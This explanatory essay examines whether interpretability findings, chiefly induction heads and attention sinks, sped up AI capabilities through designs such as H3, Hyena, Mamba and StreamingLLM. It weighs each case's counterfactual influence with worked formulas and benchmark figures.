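# When interpretability research speeds up AI capabilities: cases, publication norms and the balance with safety

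## The concern and how to test a case

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. The concern is that one team explains how part of a model works and another team uses the explanation to build a stronger model. A neural network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusts automatically, rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so developers can build a model that translates or writes code with little idea how it does so. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to identify the parts and algorithms a trained network uses.

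Safety motivates much of this work, but part of the field also aims to make models more capable or efficient. A developer who sees only a model's answers has trouble ruling out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a rare trigger. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that nobody can fully establish that a model's goals match human ones without looking inside it. They also hope that interpretability will replace some of the trial and error in designing new models, saving labour and computing power. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has a group of questions about such improvements, including how to find computations that a model can skip without affecting its output and how to create better architectures by understanding components.

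A gain in what AI systems can do, or in how efficiently they do it, is usually called a capability externality when it is an accidental result of work done for another purpose. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to thinking about catastrophic risks from AI, gives the example of a researcher who wants to improve model A's score on some safety measure. Models B and C both have the better score, but B is otherwise no more able than A, while C is also more accurate, or better at reasoning, across ordinary tasks. C's extra ability is the externality. The guide does not treat it as bad in itself, since a more able model may avoid some mistakes and may also do more damage, but it considers C's effect on overall safety less clear than B's. It recommends testing a new safety method on both the safety goal and a proxy for general ability, such as accuracy at recognising images.

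That advice suits a method that a researcher can switch on and off in a single model. It suits a published explanation much less well, because any gain appears later, in someone else's model, mixed with the effects of that team's other changes. An explanation should instead be judged by its counterfactual effect, the difference its publication made compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose that a finding leads a team to a change that halves the cost of running a model, and that a rival would have found the same change by trial and error three months later. The finding's counterfactual effect is only three months of cheaper running. Orgad and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of an action that interpretability brings about, which must be a decision "that would not have been taken otherwise".

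### Attention, activations and the tools that read them

Most of the disputed cases concern language models, which receive text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and generate text by predicting one token after another. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers changes step by step. These numbers are the model's internal activations. They vary with the text, whereas the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, stay the same afterwards.

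The transformer is the design behind most large language models, and attention is the part of it that moves information between tokens. An attention head, the component that does the moving, computes three short lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the key of each token up to that point (it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, usually with a scaling factor). This gives one score per token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

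*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose the text is "the cat sat", with one token per word, and a head working on "sat" has scores of 0 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "sat". The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, which sum to 1. The head's output is the average of the values under these weights. If the values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the output would be 0.9 + 13.4 + 7.2, or 21.5, so "cat" contributes most.

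Because the weights always sum to 1, only the differences between scores matter. Subtracting 5 from all three scores in the example does not change the weights. A standard head can shift its attention between tokens, but it cannot give every token a low weight at once, even when none of them holds anything useful.

The comparisons also take a lot of computation. For a text of *n* tokens, a head computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 scores, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and about 2 million for 2,000. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the work, so engineers say that attention's computation grows on the order of *n* squared. Anyone who wants a model to handle a long book or a large body of code has a strong reason to look for a substitute that needs less computation, or for comparisons that the model can skip.

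Running a model also takes memory. A model writes one token at a time, and for each new token its attention heads use the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Software stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and each value, one token adds 2 × 32 × 32 × 128, or about 262,000, numbers to the cache. At two bytes per number, that is roughly half a megabyte per token, so a document of 100,000 tokens fills about 52 gigabytes. A finding about which entries engineers can safely delete makes the model cheaper to run, which counts as a capability externality even though the model gets no smarter.

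Other cases involve tools that read a model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from them. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher records the activations while the model answers many questions, marks which answers were right, and trains the classifier to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Often the classifier just multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a system could use these readings to decide whether to return a model's answer or pass the question on. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but it takes a separate experiment to test whether the model uses it.

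A probe also requires the researcher to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that expands an activation of, say, 4,000 numbers into 64,000 features and then rebuilds the original from them. In a common version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … )

where *x* is the activation, *x̂* is the rebuilt copy, each *f* is the strength of one feature, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The first term is small when the copy is accurate. The second is small when most features are at zero, so training settles on a description in which only a few features are active at once. A researcher then collects the texts that activate a feature most strongly and tries to say what they have in common. Sometimes there is a plain answer, such as legal language or a particular city, and sometimes nobody can find one.

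### Three routes from explanation to capability

AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan distinguished three ways interpretability might make models more capable. In 2023, they recommended that the field choose who sees each result based on its risk.

The most obvious way interpretability research can speed up capabilities is through a direct insight, where the work itself produces the improvement. For example, a change meant to make a network easier to understand might also make it more efficient. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no instance of this at the time.

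Interpretability can also motivate someone else's idea. Another group may use a finding about how existing models work to decide what a new model should be able to do, and then invent a way to do it. Orgad and colleagues give the example of representation fine-tuning, which they describe as inspired by earlier interpretability findings. This method adapts a trained model to a task by editing its activations while leaving its parameters unchanged.

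The last route is a tool that speeds up engineering. It helps engineers find faults sooner or choose better data, without anyone needing a new idea about architecture. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, are one example. Orgad and colleagues cite a robot-learning project that used them to find and remove harmful demonstrations, and that matched or beat the best earlier results with 33% of the original training data.

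These routes leave very different evidence. A direct insight appears in the interpretability paper itself, with quantitative results. A motivation appears, if at all, in the introduction of a later paper by other people. A tool may leave no public evidence, since a company that debugs its models faster has no need to explain how. A count based on publications will therefore find too few cases of the tool route, and perhaps too many of the motivation route, because researchers can easily credit earlier work out of courtesy.

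### Four questions to ask of a case

An anecdote about interpretability and capability is easy to tell and hard to weigh. Four questions help:

1. Do the later authors credit the finding?
2. What gain did they measure, and against what baseline?
3. Did the gain last at scale, or enter a released model?
4. Was there another path to the same improvement?

Credit is the easiest to check, but a citation alone is weak evidence of it. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) assembled a graph of 185,384 papers around the two main conferences on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. They looked at the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability and analysis. According to automatic labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar, 28 of the 50 did not draw heavily on any work from the field, though papers in this group often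 cited it. *From Insights to Actions* concludes that the most influential work acknowledges the field's findings but is probably not driven by them. There is more sign of influence further down the ranking, where more than a third of the outside papers that drew heavily on one of the field's ten most-cited works proposed a new method. That figure is some evidence for the motivation route, but it covers a broad field. "Analysis" there includes data sets that measure stereotypes in a model's output, and some of the new methods built on those rather than on any account of how a model works inside.

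If later authors say they designed a component because of a finding, that is much stronger evidence of the finding's influence than a citation. Orgad and colleagues write that the discovery of induction heads directly influenced the design of the newer Mamba architecture. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it will come next. But Orgad and colleagues are interpretability researchers arguing that their field is useful, so a statement from Mamba's own designers would be stronger evidence.

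The size of a gain means little without a baseline. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers grade "on a curve" when they compare their methods only with one another. They want comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as prompting (wording the request better) and fine-tuning (training the model further). In AxBench, a benchmark for methods of steering a language model's behaviour, these alternatives often did better than the interpretability methods. The same standard applies to concerns about capability. If a change that came from interpretability improves a model by 5%, but spending the same computing power on plain training improves it by 6%, a capable developer gains nothing from the finding. A fair comparison also covers tasks the change was not meant to affect, since a gain on one task may come with a loss on another.

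Even a fair comparison in the paper that introduces a technique is only initial evidence that the technique works. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, advises against treating such a paper as the main evidence. The technique's inventors chose the tasks, the rival methods and the model size, and probably put more effort into tuning their own method than the others. Results from small models are especially risky to rely on, because a designer can build into a small network something that a large one would learn from its data anyway, and the advantage then shrinks as the model grows. Better evidence would be a replication by another team at larger scale, or the technique's use in a model that a company releases and has to pay to run.

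A technique's absence from released models is harder to interpret. Companies often keep their designs secret, so a technique may be in use without outsiders knowing. The same LessWrong commenter points out that, before a technique has really good results, a laboratory's decision to invest in it depends heavily on chance, such as the taste of its research leaders and whether a good engineer is free. Adoption is therefore considerable evidence of a real gain, but a short period without it is only weak evidence that there is none.

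The question about other paths is the hardest to answer because it asks about something that didn't happen. Mosbach and colleagues put a version of it to 138 researchers and practitioners. Most agreed that without findings from interpretability and analysis, progress in language processing between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower but not impossible. Respondents who worked in the field rated its effect lower than outsiders did, although one might expect them to favor their own work. They may know the field's average paper better, while outsiders see only the famous ones. Of the five areas in the survey, respondents thought the engineering of large language models, the area closest to the present concern, had gained the least, and 31% considered interpretability and analysis unimportant for it.

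These are opinions from a skewed sample. Doctoral students made up 41.3% of respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The survey also deliberately left "progress" undefined. Still, "slower, but not impossible" is a sensible form of answer, because it turns a vague question about influence into one about delay. The delay can sometimes be estimated for a single case. If another team reached the same design from a different starting point, without knowing of the interpretability result, the date of its work sets an upper limit on the delay.

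## Induction heads and the search for a replacement for attention

Induction heads are among the best-documented cases of an interpretability finding influencing the design of new models. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described these heads in very small transformers in 2021 and published a longer study in March 2022. Nine months later, a team based mainly at Stanford University presented H3, a substitute for attention that needs less computation, and named the Anthropic work as an influence. Some AI safety researchers saw H3 as the first real example of interpretability research speeding up capabilities, which had until then been a theoretical worry.

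### How an induction head works

When a text contains token A immediately followed by token B, and A later appears again (A B … A), the repetition suggests that B comes next. An attention head at the second A can easily find the first A, because it compares tokens by content. But the head needs to find B, and B's own content doesn't show which token came before it.

Two heads in different layers solve this together. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain the mechanism, which runs as follows:

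1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies information across. The numbers for B now also record that A came just before.
2. At the second A, the induction head in a later layer forms a query from A and compares it with keys that record each token's predecessor. B gets a high score.
3. The induction head copies B's identity into its output, which makes the model more likely to predict B.

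A standard transformer needs at least two layers for this, since the second head uses the first one's output. A and B can be any tokens, including a pair that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where memorised common word pairs don't help.

They also compared a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after its induction heads formed. The later version was better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which the paragraph repeats. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

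### The claim about in-context learning

A language model usually predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones because it has more context. Researchers call this in-context learning, and users rely on it when they put a few worked examples in a prompt. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The loss is higher when the model gives the correct token a lower probability.

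"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesized that induction heads provide most of the in-context learning in large transformers. Literal copying could hardly do that, so the paper proposed that the heads also match tokens that are only similar. A head could then translate a sentence by finding the foreign word that resembles the current one and predicting something like the word after it.

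The first evidence came from tracking 34 transformers during training. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the gap between their loss on the 50th token of a text and their lower loss on the 500th jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when calculated with natural logarithms). This gap, a measure of in-context learning, then stayed roughly constant. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never formed them and never developed much in-context learning.

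Two things can appear together without one causing the other, so the team also changed the architecture. In a standard transformer, B's key records its predecessor only if an earlier head has copied it there. The modified version mixes each key with the key of the previous token:

*k*′ⱼ = *a* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *a*) *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here *k*ⱼ is the original key of token *j*, *k*′ⱼ is the new one, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1, learned separately for each head. This "smeared" key lets a single layer do what otherwise takes two. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they did without the change.

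The strongest evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning came from removing heads from trained models. In small attention-only transformers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. The other evidence is less direct. Some heads that copy literal sequences also handled more abstract patterns, including translation, and the known mechanism could plausibly extend to such patterns. Many measurements also changed smoothly between small models and large ones.

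Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for full-scale models was mainly correlational. They had no removal experiments for these models and only 15 snapshots of each one's training. They also suggested that the jump might instead mark the point when layers learn to use one another's output, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that contribute to in-context learning. Even if induction heads explain only part of in-context learning, someone designing a new architecture has a reason to check whether a substitute for attention can look up what followed an earlier token.

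### Two small tests and a new layer

The substitute that the Stanford team wanted to improve was the state space model, which carries a fixed-size running state instead of comparing every pair of tokens. At each token it updates the state and computes an output:

*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

The input at token *i* is *u*ᵢ, the state is *x*ᵢ and the output is *y*ᵢ. Training sets the matrices **A**, **B**, **C** and **D**, which in the simplest case are single numbers. If **A** is 0.5 and **B** is 1, the inputs 4, 0, 0 give the states 4, 2, 1, so the effect of the first input halves with each token. To generate the next token, the model needs only the latest state, so its memory use doesn't grow with the text, as it would with a key-value cache.

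By 2022 state space models did well on audio and time series but trailed transformers on language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small artificial tasks to investigate why. The "induction head" task gives the model a sequence of 30 tokens in which a special marker appears once in the middle and again at the end. The model must produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In the second task, associative recall, the model must remember several pairs. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, the correct answer is 2.

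Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on each task. Attention scored 100% on both. S4D, an existing state space model, scored 35.6% on induction and 86.0% on recall. Gated State Spaces, a design meant for language, scored 6.8% and 78.0%. Random guessing would score 5% and 25%. The team concluded that the state space models lacked the ability to remember a token that appears after a particular event and the ability to compare tokens across the sequence.

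H3 adds both. Like attention, it computes a query, a key and a value for each token, here written *Q*, *K* and *V*. It then combines them with two state space models and two multiplications:

output = *Q* × diagonal(shift(*K*) × *V*)

The shift model holds recent inputs, so it can move a signal along by one token. The diagonal model can keep a value for the rest of the text. A head that handles only the key "a" shows how this solves associative recall. Its *K* and *Q* are 1 at every "a" and 0 elsewhere, and its *V* is the number at each number token and 0 at each letter. The diagonal model adds up its inputs.

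| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| shift(*K*) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *V* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| shift(*K*) × *V* | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Q* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

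The first multiplication stores a value only if "a" came just before it, and the second releases the value only when "a" returns. Fu and colleagues use a construction like this, with a separate head for every key, to prove that an H3 layer can solve the task, though a trained layer may solve it differently. In their tests, H3 scored 100% on induction and 99.8% on recall.

### What the H3 team credited

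Like the previous-token head in the induction circuit, the shift in H3 makes the preceding token available at the current one. Fu and colleagues nearly draw this parallel in an appendix, where they sketch a two-layer attention model, "inspired by the construction" of Olsson and colleagues, that solves associative recall. They note that its first layer approximates a shift matrix.

The H3 paper also describes its test tasks as "inspired by" Anthropic's 2022 paper, and cites that paper's argument that variants of these tasks account for most of a transformer's in-context learning. In a discussion of related research, it cites Anthropic's 2021 paper on small transformers and states that such explorations "have informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages", meaning both the layer and the test tasks.

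Interpretability was one influence among several. Fu and colleagues say that H3 was also inspired by linear attention, a 2020 variant of attention that replaces the softmax so that a running sum can take the place of pairwise comparisons. H3's queries, keys, values and multiplications come from linear attention. They cite a 2016 paper on neural networks with short-term memory, which predates the transformer, for associative recall. The induction-head work gave them a reason to think that recall was the skill to fix, and a second task that tested it.

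### How much H3 gained

Fu and colleagues next trained models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that a model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. Some of the models were hybrids, with two attention layers and state space layers elsewhere.

| Model | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
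|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not tested |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

A transformer of the same size, trained with the same settings, had a perplexity of 20.6, so H3 alone closed most of the gap between state space models and attention. But its advantage over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2 when both models were given two attention layers. The H3 hybrid beat the transformer by 1.0 point, and the Gated State Spaces hybrid beat it by 0.8, even though Gated State Spaces alone had failed the induction task. Most of the H3 hybrid's success therefore came from mixing the two kinds of layer, an idea that Fu and colleagues credit to the designers of Gated State Spaces.

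The team also trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid had a perplexity of 6.0, against 6.2 for GPT-Neo, a publicly available transformer. At 2.7 billion, the figures were 5.4 and 5.7. These gains are modest, and another group had trained the GPT-Neo models. The team made a more closely matched comparison in short runs at 125 million parameters, training both designs on the same amount of text. The hybrid's lead shrank from 0.9 points after 5 billion tokens to 0.6 after 10 billion and 0.5 after 15 billion.

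Without its two attention layers, H3 was much weaker on practical tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the small pure H3 model averaged 40.4% with no worked examples in the prompt, compared with 50.8% for GPT-Neo and 53.9% for the hybrid. Although H3 had passed two small recall tests, the pure model did especially badly on ReCoRD, in which a model fills a gap in a sentence with a name from a news article. It scored 15.8%, compared with 55.0% for the hybrid.

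The gain in speed was larger. With 1.3 billion parameters and prompts of 512 tokens, the hybrid generated 1,980 tokens per second and a transformer 1,340. With prompts of 1,536 tokens, the hybrid generated 1,240 and the transformer 520, which made the hybrid 2.4 times as fast. That advantage comes from the fixed-size state, which every state space model has. To make training faster, Fu and colleagues also wrote FlashConv, software that fits the calculations to the memory and arithmetic units of graphics processors. Neither the fixed-size state nor FlashConv depends on findings about induction heads. Interpretability helped improve the quality of the predictions, and lower quality had been the main reason not to use the faster models.

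### Harder tests and later models

Several members of the H3 team went on to work on Hyena, which uses no attention. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) builds it from long convolutions and gates. A convolution mixes earlier tokens using weights that depend only on how far back each token is. A gate multiplies the result by numbers computed from the current token, so the weighting also depends on what that token is. Hyena alternates the two, and H3 is a special case of this scheme.

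Poli and colleagues also credit interpretability research. They describe their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and write that associative recall had been "successfully used to guide the design of H3". They made the recall task harder, with more possible tokens and much longer sequences, and used it to choose how to build Hyena's convolutions. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena answered 97.2% of recall questions correctly and H3 answered 0.6%.

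Poli and colleagues reported that Hyena roughly matched a transformer on ordinary text at 355 million parameters. After 15 billion training tokens, Hyena had a perplexity of 9.2 and the transformer 9.1, and Hyena used about 18% less computation. At around 125 million parameters, it saved almost none. Hyena ran twice as fast as a well-optimised version of attention on sequences of 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000, but it was no faster below about 4,000.

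Hyena did worse than a transformer when the comparison used a stronger baseline. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), which shared two authors with the Hyena paper, tested Hyena against a transformer with more recent design choices. With about 360 million parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the transformer had a perplexity of 9.44, compared with 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3. Poli and colleagues had compared Hyena with an older transformer design at the same amount of training, and both had a perplexity of 9.8.

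Arora and colleagues then picked out tokens that completed a pair of words seen earlier in the same text, leaving out pairs common enough in training for a model to have memorised. These tokens made up only 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between attention and its alternatives. A transformer with 70 million parameters did better on them than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

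Arora and colleagues explained that designs that had passed the recall tests still failed at recall because the tests were too easy. Each sequence contained one question, always in the same position, and the vocabulary was usually under 50 tokens. Real text requires many lookups, at varying distances, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. They proposed a test called multi-query associative recall, in which a model might read "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and then have to supply the values for A, C, F, E and B in turn.

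Two-layer attention models solved this test at every length tried, with 8,192 possible tokens and 64 numbers to represent each token. Models built from convolutions and gates stayed below 90% accuracy unless they had at least as many numbers per token as there were tokens in the sequence, up to 512. A convolution applies a fixed weight at each distance between tokens, but the distance between a word and its repeat changes from text to text. Attention computes its weights from the tokens, so it can adjust to that change.

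To test whether recall was the cause, the team added three attention layers to a simple convolution model and let them act only on tokens that had already appeared in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44. When the layers acted on random tokens instead, with the same amount of computation, perplexity rose to 12.94. With unrestricted attention in those three layers, the model reached 8.59, beating the transformer with 18% less computation. This is good evidence that the convolution model's weakness was recall, and that a few attention layers can fix it.

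Multi-query recall soon became a standard tool for people who design these models. Based, a later model from the same group, combines linear attention with ordinary attention over a short window of recent tokens. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) uses multi-query recall as one of several small tasks for choosing among designs. *Revealing and Mitigating the Local Pattern Shortcuts of Mamba* (2024) extends the task to look for weaknesses in a model already in use.

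That model, Mamba, is the most direct link between H3 and commercial systems. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, released it with Albert Gu in December 2023. Its basic block adapts H3's, and its main innovation is that the way it updates its state depends on the current token. Gu and Dao also tested Mamba on an induction task, which shows that they cared about this skill, though they may have had other reasons for designing the model as they did. Orgad and colleagues' statement that induction heads directly influenced Mamba's design is therefore plausible, but the easiest influence to trace is indirect, through H3.

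The chip maker Nvidia uses Mamba layers alongside a few attention layers in its Nemotron models. Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next, two released models from Chinese developers, also combine some attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size state and need less compute. They resemble the H3 hybrid, but this is weak evidence of influence, since hybrids of this kind existed before H3. Nemotron is linked to H3 through Mamba, but this does not show that its designers needed the induction-head finding. Lawrence Chan has argued that gains credited to interpretability have generally not lasted as models grew. This looks right for the original H3 layer, which later designs replaced. The hybrid approach has lasted, but interpretability contributed less to it.

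### Would associative recall have been enough?

Associative recall is much older than induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace it to models of memory from 1969 and 1982, and to tests of neural networks in 2014 and 2016. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) lists "induction" as another name for associative recall. A team that had never heard of induction heads could have tested a state space model on the 2016 version of the task and seen it fail.

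S4D's 86% on the recall task that Fu and colleagues used might not have seemed very striking on its own, because it looks like the score of a model that needs tuning. Its 35.6% on the induction task, and the near-random 6.8% of Gated State Spaces, are much harder to dismiss. The induction task made the weakness obvious, although longer sequences would have done the same for the recall task, as the Hyena experiments later showed. Olsson and colleagues also provided evidence that the skill matters for in-context learning as a whole. Without that evidence, recall would have been one toy problem among many, and a designer would have had less reason to build a layer around it.

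Arora and colleagues located the problem without looking inside a model. They sorted its errors on ordinary text, which requires only its predictions. They knew the earlier research and had recall in mind when they started. But the errors were concentrated in such a small and recognisable group of tokens that an engineer comparing the two kinds of model would probably have noticed the pattern soon, even without that background.

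The history of RWKV, a rival to H3 that also avoids standard attention, supports the same conclusion. Its creator, Bo Peng, released a first version in 2021, before the longer Anthropic study. When Arora and colleagues compared models of about 360 million parameters, RWKV had a perplexity of 9.79, better than both Hyena and H3. They tested a 2023 version, which may have benefited from ideas published after the first release, and its design differs from H3's. Still, a project with a different starting point reached at least the same quality in about the same time.

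The finding therefore probably sped up work on attention-free models by a matter of months. Nobody has measured this effect, and the estimate is based on one rival design and on how easily others could have found the same weakness. The effect on hybrids was probably even smaller, because the Gated State Spaces hybrid was already within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid.

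## Attention sinks and the redesign of attention

The H3 team and its successors replaced attention in most or all of a model's layers, whereas research on attention sinks is associated with smaller changes that leave attention in place. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in a text, that receives much attention although its content is irrelevant. Engineers have used the finding to run chatbots on very long conversations, and OpenAI and Alibaba have both released models whose attention heads have a way to contribute nothing to the output other than attending to a sink token. This makes the link to commercial models easier to establish than it was for induction heads, but it is harder to show that the finding led to the redesign.

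### Why the first token gets the leftover attention

Most attention heads are useful only some of the time. An induction head, for instance, has nothing to copy when the current token hasn't appeared before. The best output would then be close to zero, but softmax makes the weights sum to 1 whatever the scores are. If a head gives equal scores to 1,000 tokens, each gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the mean of their irrelevant values to the current token's activations.

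A head can avoid most of this harm by giving nearly all its weight to one token whose value is close to zero. That token has to be available every time, and in a language model only the first token is, because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, first released in 2023. They argued that this availability makes the first tokens the easiest ones for training to turn into sinks. They averaged the attention in Llama-2-7B, a Meta model, over 256 short sentences and found that heads in the first two layers attended mostly to recent tokens, while heads in later layers attended heavily to the first token.

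Other researchers had already seen parts of this pattern. In *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, MIT Han Lab's retrospective on the discovery, Xiao cites a 2019 study of BERT, an older language model. The researchers found that BERT's attention heads often attended to full stops and to the marker that separates two passages, and suggested that this let a head do nothing.

In the summer of 2023, when Xiao was an intern at Meta, other researchers there found something similar in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat the patches as tokens. The models were using patches of plain background as scratch space, and these patches attracted a lot of attention. To remedy this, the researchers added a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't represent any part of the image. The similar results in language and vision models suggest that sinks come from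 attention itself rather than from anything specific to language.

### Keeping four tokens

Xiao and colleagues found attention sinks while trying to limit the size of a chatbot's key-value cache, which grows throughout a conversation. The obvious method is to keep only the latest tokens. They tested this and several alternatives with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, far more than the roughly 4,000 the model was trained to handle.

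| Tokens the model can attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| All earlier tokens | 5,641 |
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| Latest tokens, with keys and values recomputed at every step | 5.43 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

A perplexity above 5,000 means that the model's output is nonsense. When the cache held only the latest tokens, the model collapsed as soon as the first tokens dropped out, because removing them shrinks the denominator of the softmax. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.95 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.05. If the software deletes the first token, the other weights must sum to 1, so each becomes 20 times as large. A head that was contributing almost nothing now adds a large amount of irrelevant material, and the same thing happens in heads throughout the model.

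To test whether the content of the first tokens matters, Xiao and colleagues replaced the book's first four tokens with line breaks. The model still attended heavily to those positions and predicted almost as well. Its attention heads depended on having tokens there, but hardly on which tokens they were.

StreamingLLM, the method that came out of this, changes only how software manages the cache:

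1. It keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens permanently.
2. It keeps a fixed number of the latest tokens and deletes the oldest of these whenever a new one arrives.
3. It numbers the tokens by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 of the text, the model treats them as 0 to 6 and the next token as 7, so it never meets a position number larger than those in its training.

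With this method, models from four families kept a stable perplexity over 4 million tokens. StreamingLLM was up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the keys and values, which was the only earlier method that worked. It also saves memory. At half a megabyte per token, as in the earlier example, a cache of 1,024 tokens takes about half a gigabyte however long the conversation lasts. But the model can't use anything the software has deleted. Xiao and colleagues are clear that their method doesn't extend a model's memory, so a chatbot could talk all day and be unable to answer a question about the morning. (A later method, DuoAttention, keeps the full cache for the heads that need old tokens.)

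Keeping the first tokens helps some models more than others. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 3,360 without them, 11.88 with one, 9.59 with four and 9.54 with eight. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only to 17.90 without them, and keeping one brought it back down to 12.12.

Software companies adopted the method quickly. By MIT Han Lab's account, Intel added it to its tools in October 2023, Hugging Face to its widely used Transformers library in December, and Nvidia to TensorRT-LLM in January 2024. The lab, which is Xiao's group, has an interest in showing its influence, but anyone can check these public software releases. The finding made models cheaper to run. It is less clearly a capability externality, because Xiao and colleagues intended that gain, and it is debatable whether their analysis counts as interpretability.

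### Other explanations of sinks

If sinks are useful, a designer who removes them may lose that benefit. MIT Han Lab summarises later studies of why sinks form and what they do. Gu and colleagues traced sinks to softmax's requirement that attention weights sum to 1, and found that sinks didn't form when they replaced softmax with operations without that requirement. Barbero and colleagues argued that sinks keep a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. Each layer blends information from different tokens, which can blur the distinctions between them after many layers, but a head that attends to the sink adds little to this blending. They found sinks in 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model.

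Sun and colleagues connected sinks with massive activations, a few internal values that are vastly larger than the rest. These large values make it harder to store activations at low precision, because a scale wide enough for the largest value leaves little detail for the others.

A small experiment supports the view that sinks absorb attention a head has no use for. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained transformers of about a million parameters to find a value hidden in a sequence. The first token received 31.6% of the attention on average when training also required a prediction at every position, but only 4.9% when just the final answer counted, and the model found the value about as often in both cases. The three runs behind the 31.6% average varied widely (45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%), but all three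 runs of the other version were near 5%, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear. The result fits the view because a head that must produce an output at every position often has nothing to contribute.

### The extra term in OpenAI's softmax

A designer can let a head do nothing by adding a term to the denominator of the softmax:

*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*b*) + exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

As before, *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The new number *b* acts like the score of an imaginary token whose value vector is zero. If three tokens all score −3, standard softmax gives each a weight of 0.33. With *b* at 0, exp(*b*) is 1 and each weight falls to 0.04, so only 13% of the head's attention goes to real tokens. The rest goes to the imaginary token and has no effect on the output.

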